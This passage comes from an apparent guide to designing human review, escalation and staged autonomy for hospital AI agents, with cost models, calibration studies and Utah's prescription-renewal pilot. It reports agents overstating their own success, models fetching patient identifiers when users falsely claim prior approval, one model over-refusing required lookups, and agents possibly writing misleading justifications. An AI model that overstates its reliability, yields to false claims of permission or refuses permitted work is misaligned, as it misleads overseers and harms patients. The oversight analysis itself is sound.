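The case for review can also be stronger when actions affect each other, because one unreviewed error can cause others. If an agent files a blood result under the wrong patient, a later dose change may rely on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. When the harm per action before any knock-on errors is about a third of the cost of a review, the model's lowest-cost policy is to review about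 a fifth of actions. Without knock-on errors, it would be to review none. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, and its figures are illustrative. In practice, *L* should include the later damage, which for a misfiled result could be much larger than the cost of moving it to the right chart.

### Using an agent's confidence score

The error rate *p* is an average, and some cases are much riskier than others. Some systems therefore give each proposed action a confidence score, run the action if the score is above a cut-off, and send it to a person if not.

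If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, the break-even rate would give the cut-off directly. With the better reviewers, the agent could send records without approval when its chance of being wrong was below 0.09%, or its score was above 99.91%. An agent that reports confidence in whole percentages would have to report 100% to meet that cut-off.

A model's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers scored 80% are correct 80% of the time. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions each. It measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with a gap of 6 percentage points, and GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 12.7. Averaged across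 the models, the gap was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Even a gap of 4.1 points is over 40 times the 0.09% break-even rate, so the scores are far too imprecise to use directly as probabilities when deciding whether sending records needs approval.

Confidence scores must also rank right answers above wrong ones if they are to help people choose which answers to review. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help with that choice. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), two openly available models were strongly overconfident on medical questions. A simple correction removed most of the calibration error, but holding back low-confidence answers helped substantially only with the most accurate model.

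Confidence scores for whole tasks can be less reliable than scores for single answers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model had completed each of 100 coding tasks. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, whose agent had succeeded in 35% of the tasks, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had succeeded in 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had succeeded in 27%. Rescaling GPT's estimates nearly eliminated their calibration error, but they were higher for a successful task than for a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

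Training may reduce some of this overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the outcome of its task, and cut its calibration error from 42 points to below 12 in a simulated household. Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points by asking the model to look for bugs instead of whether the work was correct. A hospital could try the second method immediately, for instance by asking a model to find reasons why the chosen recipient might be the wrong one.

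### Choosing the cut-off

With a higher cut-off, fewer errors go through without review, but more cases go to people. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 1,373 medical exam questions. The results show that this trade-off can be steep.

| Share of answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Errors accepted per 1,000 questions |
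|---|---|---|
| 93.2% (all those with a score of 0.9 or more) | 85.9% | About 131 |
| 52.8% (only the highest scores) | 94.2% | About 31 |

Accepting only the highest scores would avoid about three-quarters of these errors, but people would have to answer 472 questions per 1,000 instead of 68. The test also included questions with no correct answer, so ordinary exam questions would probably give better results. On difficult diagnostic cases, where every question had a correct answer, a cut-off of 0.9 accepted 71.1% of answers, and 91.1% of those accepted were correct.

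The same study tested Jev, a cheaper model that picks from a list of options and gives each a probability. Jev's scores on the exam questions were better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol's, but Jev was no more accurate when the researchers accepted a similar share of answers from each model. A hospital should base its cut-off on the measured error rate among actions that score above it. It can measure this by checking a sample of the agent's actions at each score level, and should repeat the check when the model changes.

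Missing information is a particular danger because an agent may not realise that it needs help. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested GPT-5 on 500 medical questions and found that its confidence (81%) was close to its accuracy (83%). When they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, but was more likely to give a wrong answer with confidence above 80% (43% of questions, against 19% for GPT-5). A confidence cut-off would therefore have stopped many of the mistakes that GPT-5 didn't flag. If an action depends on a particular fact, such as a recent potassium result, software should check that the fact is there rather than rely on the agent to notice that it's missing.

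A model's internal probabilities may be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found this for every model it tested. Suppliers don't always release these probabilities, however, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs recalibrating before it can be treated as a probability. That seems right for hospitals too, although most of this evidence comes from exam questions, games and code, not from tool calls on patients' records.

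### Why one cut-off doesn't suit every tier

The table shows why a single cut-off for the whole agent, such as the 95% a vendor might suggest, works badly. Its figures assume accurate scores, a 35% catch rate, and losses and review costs that differ across three of the hospital's tools.

| Action | Loss per error | Review and delay | Break-even error rate | Lowest score for running alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
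| Remind a patient | $20 | $0.50 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Send records to an outside clinic | $5,000 | $4 | 0.23% | 99.77% |
| Change a medication order | $20,000 | $5 | 0.07% | 99.93% |

With a cut-off of 95%, staff would review some reminders unnecessarily. The agent could also make a medication change without review that had a 5% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of $1,000.

Yu and colleagues found a similar gap within a single task. Their software predicts days when the Columbia River is dangerously warm for salmon. They assumed that missing such a day is as bad as doing 100 reviews, and that a false alarm is as bad as doing three. If reviewers never make mistakes, a prediction of "safe" needs review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a prediction of "dangerous" needs it only above 33%. Similarly, when a hospital agent sorts patients' messages, wrongly marking one "not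 urgent" is much worse than wrongly marking one "urgent".

Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers can't handle every case that qualifies, they should take those with the largest expected saving, which aren't always those with the lowest confidence. At a 35% catch rate, reviewing a reminder with a confidence score of 90% prevents $0.70 of expected losses, while reviewing an outgoing record with a score of 99% prevents $17.50.

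The agent's score should only add reviews, never remove them. At the example hospital, a prescriber has to approve every medication change, even when the score is 99.99%.

### What the formula handles badly

The loss from a privacy breach has no market price. A hospital can estimate the cost of investigating a misdirected letter and notifying the patient, but not the harm to Ms Reyes if a housing office learns that she is in addiction treatment. The break-even error rate depends heavily on the hospital's guess at that harm. With the better reviewers, the rate is 0.89% for a loss of $500 and 0.009% for a loss of $50,000.

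A hospital that can't put an exact price on a breach can instead calculate how expensive a breach must be to justify review. If the agent misdirects 0.1% of records and reviewers catch 35% of the errors, a $4 review of each record saves money on average when a breach costs more than about $11,400. A privacy officer may find it easier to judge whether a breach would cost at least that much than to name an exact figure. If the officer thinks a breach of addiction records would but a breach of ordinary referrals wouldn't, the hospital has a reason to set different approval rules for them.

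Sensitivity affects this calculation mainly through *L*, so it doesn't determine by itself whether an action needs approval. Suppose wrongly disclosing an addiction record costs $50,000, whether the agent sends it to the wrong clinic or shows it to the wrong doctor. If clerks catch 90% of misdirected records, reviewing outgoing records pays when the error rate is above 0.009%. For reads inside the hospital, a reviewer knows little that the software hasn't already checked, and might catch 1% of the bad requests. Even if each review cost only $1, reviewing these reads would pay only when the error rate was above 0.2%, about 22 times the threshold for sending the same record out.

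Average cost doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from smaller, more frequent losses. A 0.1% chance of a $5,000 breach and a one-in-ten-million chance of a $50 million breach both cost $5 per action on average, but only the second breach could close a clinic. The hospital also can't estimate such a small chance from its own logs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that the upper limit on the error rate stays above zero even after a test with no errors.

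Hard limits are the best safeguard because they don't depend on an estimate of how likely harm is. A tool that can send only one patient's file at a time can't send the whole archive in a single call, and a daily cap limits the damage from repeated calls. Anthropic uses hard limits in Claude Code's automated check, which is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. Organisations can add their own limits, but a user can still run a blocked command by hand. A hospital that uses this approach should also restrict what users can run by hand.

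Lonkar proposes a similar limit in a framework for financial documents. For each critical field, such as an amount or an account number, a system must keep the upper estimate of its error rate below a fixed maximum, regardless of its average performance. A hospital could set maximums for errors in the patient's identity, the drug, the dose and the recipient. The framework is theoretical, and each organisation has to choose its own limits.

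Averages can also hide harm to particular patients. Suppose 5% of patients have two surnames, and the agent misdirects 1.2% of their records but only 0.02% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 0.079%, just below the 0.09% break-even rate, so the agent would run without review, even though its error rate for patients with two surnames is more than 13 times the break-even rate. The hospital should calculate *p* separately for groups it has reason to worry about, then fix the name matching or require approval for records of patients with two surnames.

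The same error can also harm some patients more than others. Sending an address to the wrong person could be fatal for a patient hiding from a violent partner. If the hospital estimated losses from lost wages or likely legal settlements, it would count the same harm as smaller for a poorer patient. It can avoid this by using a standard figure regardless of income, and a higher one for patients who have asked for extra protection.

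The calculation should cover only the actions that remain after an organisation has applied its legal and ethical limits. An insurer in California can't let an agent deny care without a doctor's review, even if the review costs more than it saves, and a hospital can't sell a patient's records without authorization, even if the expected fine is small. If reviewers perform badly at a legally required review, the organisation must keep the review and give them more time or better evidence.

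Hard limits can also cause harm, since a blocked transfer can leave an emergency doctor without a patient's history. Separate thresholds for privacy and clinical harm make conflicts between the two easier to see. The hospital sets a maximum rate of misdirected records and a maximum rate of harmful clinical errors, and requires approval if the agent exceeds either, so good clinical results can't offset careless handling of data. The clinical rate has to include harm from waiting, and someone must decide in advance which threshold prevails when they conflict. The clinical threshold should prevail for an unconscious patient in another hospital's emergency department.

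## Routing, deadlines and staffing for escalated cases

Once a threshold sends a case to a person, the hospital needs that person to be on duty and able to answer.

### Triggers and recipients

Five kinds of event can escalate a case. At the example hospital, they might go to these people first.

| Trigger | Example | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | A dose exceeds the pharmacy's fixed limit | Pharmacist |
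| The agent's uncertainty | Two recent letters give different diagnoses | Treating clinician |
| A patient's request | A caller asks to speak to a person | A nurse if the caller mentions symptoms, otherwise the front desk |
| A reviewer's doubt | A records clerk can't tell whether a consent form covers a housing office | Privacy officer |
| An expired deadline | A prescriber hasn't answered | On-call supervisor |

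Who should receive an escalated case depends more on the question than on what triggered the escalation. Uncertainty about a dose should go to a pharmacist, for example, and uncertainty about an address to the records office. The agent can label the question, and software should then look up who is on duty. An on-call supervisor often can't approve a dose, so if the deadline passes, the supervisor should find a prescriber who can.

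Reviewers need a third answer besides "approve" and "refuse", such as "I can't tell". Without it, a clerk who is unsure has to guess, and if she refuses out of caution, the privacy officer never sees the question. Patients who ask for a person shouldn't have to give a reason.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends that clinical agents escalate when their confidence drops, when evidence is incomplete or when their advice departs from guidelines. Software can often check for missing evidence and departures from guidelines without relying on the agent's confidence, which tends to be too high.

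Prescribers seem to want escalation based on confidence. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe, while Utah was piloting an agent that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Of these clinicians, 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent halted and called a clinician when its confidence was low. They also cared whether that confidence was accurate, giving a calibrated agent 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06 on a five-point safety scale that compared each with an agent that never escalates.

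These are opinions about hypothetical agents, mostly from one university hospital system. Still, only 5.3% of the clinicians thought AI companies should have primary responsibility for setting the confidence cut-off, which is a reason to discuss a vendor's default before accepting it.

### When one case raises two questions

Suppose Mr Ortiz is unconscious in Riverside's emergency department, and a doctor there asks the example hospital's agent for his medication list. The list includes methadone from the example hospital's addiction unit, so it contains a Part 2 record. Mr Ortiz has never signed a consent for Riverside.

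A pharmacist would say that the emergency doctor needs to know about the methadone, because methadone combined with some sedatives can stop a patient breathing. The privacy officer decides whether the hospital may disclose it, and should know that Part 2 allows disclosure to medical staff in a genuine emergency when the patient can't consent. A pharmacist handling the case alone might refuse because she didn't know about this exception, while a privacy officer handling it alone might not realise that the methadone changes which drugs are safe.

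When a case needs answers from two people, the agent should ask them at the same time. If each takes ten minutes to answer, asking one after the other doubles the wait. Few hospitals have a privacy officer on duty at three in the morning, so the officer should write the rule for emergencies in advance and let the on-call supervisor apply it.

### What a request should show

Each request should state the exact action, the patient, the recipient, the evidence, the data class and what will happen if the reviewer refuses. The two reviewers in Mr Ortiz's case need different versions of the request.

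| Field | Pharmacist | Privacy officer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send the current medication list, including methadone | Send one medication list containing Part 2 data |
| Patient | Name and date of birth | Case number, with the name available on request |
| Recipient | Riverside emergency department | The same, with how the hospital verified the address |
| Evidence | Doses, dates and other current drugs | No consent on file, and the doctor's statement that the patient is unconscious |
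| Data class | Part 2 | Part 2 |
| If refused | Riverside may give a drug that is dangerous with methadone | Riverside treats him without the list |

The pharmacist needs to see the dose, but the privacy officer doesn't. The pharmacist also needs the patient's name because she may have to check the chart. Staff should write the "if refused" line for each tool in advance, since an agent that writes its own could make every request sound urgent.

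*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that the evidence be a short record of the inputs, the documents retrieved and the constraints checked, rather than a persuasive explanation. The request should also distinguish "no allergies" from "no allergies recorded". *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a framework for testing patient-facing agents, gives its top score only to agents that treat an empty field as possibly incomplete and ask the patient about it.

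Whether to show the agent's recommendation depends on why the agent is uncertain. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, 71.0% of clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options when the case was truly ambiguous. When the agent had seen too few similar cases, 46.9% preferred the clinical data with no recommendation, and 36.9% still wanted the summary of options. Leaving out the recommendation then makes sense because wrong suggestions easily sway doctors, but it requires an agent that can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

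A reviewer can often judge whether access is necessary without seeing the data. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested this with software reviewers that saw the user's request, the policy and the agent's proposed call, but none of the patient's identifiers. When one model reviewed another's calls, it blocked all 1,356 unnecessary requests for identifiers and 0.57% of the 3,832 necessary ones. The reviewer had the same rule that the researchers used to label the tasks, so these are best-case results. A person confirming that the agent chose the right patient still needs to see who the patient is.

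Notifications can also leak information. A phone alert that reads "Part 2 request for J. Ortiz" reveals to anyone who glances at the screen that he has had addiction treatment. The alert should show only that there is an urgent request. The reviewer should see the details after signing in.

### Deadlines and missed answers

A deadline should count back from the latest time the action would still help the patient. Suppose Riverside needs the medication list within 30 minutes and sending it takes two. The hospital could give each of the first two reviewers ten minutes, which leaves eight for a supervisor to phone someone. If it gave three reviewers 15 minutes each, the list could arrive after 47 minutes even though every reviewer met their deadline.

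Clinical deadlines should run day and night. A deadline for a routine privacy question can count working hours only.

When a deadline expires, the software can refuse the request, hold it or pass it to someone else.

| Fallback | Suitable example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An insurer's one-off request for records | The patient may need the change that the software refused |
| Hold | Records for an appointment next month | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it |
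| Pass on | A dose change due tonight | The second reviewer may know less about the patient |

Refusing a request is dangerous when leaving things as they are threatens the patient. If the agent asks to stop penicillin because it has found an allergy, a refusal means the patient gets the next dose. If it asks to pause a blood thinner before surgery, a refusal means the patient keeps taking it. The system should never refuse requests like these automatically because nobody answered by the deadline. It should send them to another prescriber, and then escalate to a phone call.

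*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses a stricter default, in which an action proceeds only if every relevant control allows it. This suits payments and most disclosures. The design also lets software narrow an action instead of refusing it, which is useful in medicine. For example, if nobody can decide whether to release a patient's full chart, the agent might send only the allergies and current medicines, under a rule the hospital has already approved.

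Holding a request is the easiest fallback to build, but held requests are easily forgotten. AWS warns against approval steps with no deadline or fallback, because the agent can stall indefinitely. Before anyone approves a held request, the software should check for new results. The agent should also tell the requester that the request is still waiting. Otherwise, a doctor may assume that the records have been sent.

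Passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer works best when that reviewer is on a different team. If two reviewers each answer 90% of requests by the deadline, and their absences are unrelated, at least one of them will answer 99% of requests by the deadline. Two doctors on the same ward will often be busy with the same cardiac arrest, so the figure for them would be lower.

Silence should never count as approval, as it did after 30 seconds at the Shanghai hospital.

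### Emergency access and "break the glass"

Hospitals already handle urgent access to restricted records through "break the glass" procedures, which let a clinician override the normal limits. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, an automatic log entry and a later review. The American Medical Association says that the clinician may also have to authenticate again, and that a security or compliance employee monitors each access.

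HIPAA requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic PHI in an emergency, according to eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. It doesn't specifically require break-the-glass functions. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* warns that such safeguards can create unnecessary administrative work, but says they are useful when emergency departments from outside the organization open sensitive records.

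Record systems certified in the US must support emergency access. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, expects hospitals to identify the users and set up their access before an emergency. It also expects the system to make each use auditable. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that a rule published in October retired 14 certification criteria but kept those for privacy and security.

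Sources agree less on what counts as an emergency. ONC leaves the definition to hospitals and other laws, and includes ordinary care when fast access becomes critical. RIQI's *Temporary Emergency Access* gives Rhode Island's definition for users of the state's shared health records. That definition requires a sudden condition with symptoms so severe that going without care could seriously endanger the patient's health.

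A broad definition helps patients who need quick care, but it can make exceptional access routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. Checking 50,000 overrides at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

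Letting an agent break the glass itself could weaken the safeguard, which depends on a person who has to give an honest reason and can lose their job for a false one. An agent can write a plausible reason every time and doesn't face that penalty. Nothing in the HIPAA security rule forbids giving an agent this access, since the rule lets hospitals grant access rights to "persons or software programs", and an agent could find an unconscious patient's allergies in seconds.

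Agents can also accept false claims of permission too readily. Lee and colleagues gave five models clinical tasks that didn't require a patient's identifiers. Three of the models fetched identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user simply asked the question, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed that someone had already approved all tool calls. A false claim of urgency had a smaller effect.

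The other two models did much better. GPT-5.5 fetched no unnecessary identifiers under the two stricter privacy policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched any. However, Claude was too cautious under one policy, skipping 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required. Newer models may be even harder to mislead, but emergency access shouldn't depend on whether an agent accepts what someone types.

It is safer for a clinician to break the glass and let the agent use that clinician's access for one patient and a short time. The clinician should record the reason. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing only the smallest set of records whose labels are relevant to the emergency. This would keep an old psychiatric letter out of the records released for a broken hip, but would also omit an allergy letter that nobody had labelled, so the clinician needs a quick way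 to request more records.

The log should identify both the clinician and the agent. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard, includes a separate audit trigger for emergency access in its model for record systems. This lets a privacy officer find emergency access events without searching through ordinary reads.

Removing emergency access would probably backfire. Lee and colleagues argue that blocked agent requests need a logged override that someone vouches for, because a block with no override encourages people to get around it. For example, a doctor who can't get a record through the agent may borrow a colleague's password.

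### How often clinical agents escalate

Reviewers' workload depends on how often agents escalate cases, and the most detailed figures come from a company that sells such agents. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocratic AI's phone agents, which call patients about matters such as test results and appointments. Between June and August 2025, the share of connected calls that needed a person immediately or within 24 hours fell from 3.4% to 0.77%, and immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%.

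Fewer escalations are an improvement only if the agent still escalates the patients who need it. The company reports that its escalation error rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07% between versions, and that all the errors in the newer version were harmless. It attributes the low rate to additional models that check the main model, which had an error rate of 7.4% on its own.

The 0.07% is less reassuring if it is a share of all calls, because few calls need escalating. Suppose all the errors were missed escalations and every escalation was necessary. Then 0.84% of calls needed escalating, and the agent missed 0.07%, or about one in twelve of the patients who needed a person. The company doesn't report how many errors were missed escalations. A hospital should ask any vendor what share of the patients who needed a person reached one.

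Even a low escalation rate can create a lot of work for staff. WellSpan Health, a US health system, used Hippocratic AI's agent for nearly two million conversations in 13 months. At that volume, an escalation rate of 0.77% would produce about 39 escalations a day, and a rate of 3.4% would produce about 172.

Agents sometimes escalate cases that people would wrongly leave alone. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an agent that sorts readings from patients' home monitors by urgency. In 17 cases, the agent rated the reading at least two levels more urgent than most human reviewers had. Two independent doctors re-examined these cases; one supported the agent in 88% of them and the other in 94%. The sample is small and includes only cases that the agent rated as more urgent than most reviewers did, so it doesn't show how often the agent missed something.

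### How many reviewers the work needs

If agents send 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to review, the hospital needs ten hours of review time a day. One reviewer working eight hours could finish 160 requests, leaving 40 for the next day.

Enough total hours don't guarantee quick answers, because requests arrive unevenly. A simple queue model shows how fast the wait grows. If one reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour, the average time in minutes from arrival to decision is

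60 / (20 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1% |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Going from 15 requests an hour to 18 adds 20% to the work but more than doubles the wait. With a 30-minute deadline, over a third of the requests would expire at 18 an hour, even though the reviewer can handle that many on average. Staffing that keeps a reviewer busy 90% of the time is far too thin for urgent requests, though it may look efficient to a manager.

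In the model, requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Most reviews are short and a few are long, with an average of three minutes. The reviewer takes requests in order and does nothing else, and no request leaves the queue before a decision. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time from request to decision at 18 requests an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 16.5.

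Real waits can also be longer than the model predicts. If the agent sends 30 requests at once when the morning's blood results come in, the last one waits 90 minutes at 20 reviews an hour, even if the afternoon is quiet. A pharmacist who also answers the phone will work more slowly than that.

At 18 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the average time per request from 30 minutes to just under 4. The two reviewers could handle 200 requests in an eight-hour day with an average of about 5 minutes each.

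Urgent requests can also go to the front of the queue. The example hospital's records office reviews 50 outgoing sets of records a day, at about six minutes each. With one clerk working eight hours, the model gives an average of 16 minutes from arrival to decision. If 5 of the 50 sets are urgent and go first, they take about 10 minutes on average, and the others take just under 17. Ten minutes may still be too long for an emergency department, so the hospital also needs emergency access.

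Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 full-time staff before holidays and sickness. If only a few requests arrive each night, adding the duty to an existing post, such as the night pharmacist's, is more sensible. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue. The hospital should also monitor the age of the oldest request, because even a queue with one request can contain a dangerous potassium result from two hours ago.

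Human review can cost more than use of the language model. In McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, and use of the language model accounts for 20% to 25%. For opening bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs.

These are a consulting firm's estimates for banks, and they exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Oversight could account for a larger share of a hospital's variable costs, because doctors' time is expensive, or a smaller share if the agent mostly books appointments. If the banking figures were roughly right for a hospital, halving the price of the model would cut variable costs by about 11%, while halving the time spent on oversight would cut them by about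 36%.

McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. At the example hospital, limiting the sending tool to verified addresses would save clerks 40 reviews a day, which is four hours of work.

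## Changing the level of autonomy after launch

At launch, the example hospital should have its clerks review records before the agent sends them to verified addresses, even though skipping this review would save the clerks those four hours a day. The case for dropping review depends on the agent's error rate, and the hospital can only guess at that rate until the agent has handled real referrals.

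### Four stages

A cautious launch takes each kind of action through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Run without effect | The agent proposes actions, but staff do the work as before | Its proposals match what staff did, and someone has explained every mismatch |
| Approve every action | Each action waits for a person | Enough correct actions to put the error rate below the threshold, and a measured catch rate |
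| Approve exceptions | Routine cases run alone, and unusual ones wait | Audits of the routine cases find no more errors than the hospital planned for |
| Audit samples | Nearly all cases run alone, and staff check a random sample afterwards | None, because the audits continue |

Tools can be at different stages at the same time. Reminders might reach the last stage within weeks, while medication changes should stay at the second stage because a prescriber has to sign for each one.

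Running the agent without letting its choices take effect gives better evidence per case than requiring approval does. The clerk chooses an address without seeing the agent's choice, so the agent can't sway her. The hospital can also test the agent on old referrals. At 50 a day, last year's would supply about 18,000 cases with a known destination. The test must hide anything that arrived after the referral was sent, such as the receiving clinic's reply, because it would reveal the destination. The test can't show how the agent behaves when a live tool fails halfway or a reviewer refuses a request.

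### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is running a staged launch of an AI system that renews prescriptions, made by the health technology company Doctronic, and has agreed to suspend some licensing rules for it for a year. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

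At launch, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. But the signed agreement set no count by class. It listed 192 drugs, so 250 patients could have meant only one or two for many drugs. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of late October 2026, each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

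The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring from the list of drugs it may renew. The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the list, which includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo calls kidney tests relevant.

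The agreement requires the system to pass a case to a physician when pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, when information conflicts, or when the case falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to one. But if the system can't match a patient to a prescription, the agreement requires it to give the patient a technical support address, even though someone who has run out of blood pressure tablets needs a clinician more.

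In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, replying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a fair answer for the first phase, provided the reviewers can see the information that matters.

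The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a record of dispensed drugs leaves out things a full chart may show, such as recent laboratory results or a new diagnosis. Its memo recommended encouraging patients to share their charts or accept a free telehealth appointment, but not requiring either. The office reasoned that many ordinary renewals are based on equally limited information, and that a requirement would exclude patients without a regular doctor (about 22% of Utah adults, by one estimate).

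The memo also proposed stricter rules for three drugs that prevent blood clots. The system would ask about bleeding before every refill and pass any "yes" to a physician, and patients would need current laboratory results and regular visits. By late October, the state had removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The office's published list of contract changes doesn't mention the bleeding questions.

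### What the first results show

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. At least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it.

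TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the first reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Physicians also judged 31% of the system's escalations too cautious, or about 9% of all requests (0.28 × 0.31).

The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has started an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but doctors who disagree with each other in several cases out of 100 can't measure an error rate of one in 1,000 by how often they agree with the system.

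Early safety reports were also favourable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports that the office had heard of no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. However, outside testers who tried to attack the system found possible weaknesses.

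About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The state's October FAQ doesn't report that any drug group has moved past that phase. It gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and states that the office would decide whether to continue it, but doesn't announce a decision.

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, other Utah pilots set numerical thresholds for moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians over 250 requests, then more than 99% over the next 1,000. For newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no case in which the system ignored a mandatory stop. In one of these pilots, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One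 State* (2026) reports that physicians review its first 100 patients beforehand and the next 400 afterwards.

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed afterwards | Agreement required | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients, in the original agreement | No figure | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% | Monthly random samples |
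| Nolla | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 95% | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first gate whether its agreement rate is 91% or 97%, but only the 97% figure would pass the 95% gate. Before collecting any results, a hospital therefore has to define "agreement", including whether a request for more information counts as a disagreement.

It should also put the later phases in writing. Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case.

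### How much a clean record proves

If reviewers check *n* actions and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5%.

After 250 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. For outgoing records, the hospital wants a rate below the 0.09% break-even point calculated earlier, or one error in 1,125. That takes about 3,400 clean cases (3 × 1,125), or 68 days at 50 a day.

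Luck can determine whether an agent passes these tests. An agent that misdirects one set of records in 200 has a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error. An agent that misdirects one set in 2,000, well below the threshold, has only an 18% chance of completing the longer test of 3,400 cases without an error.

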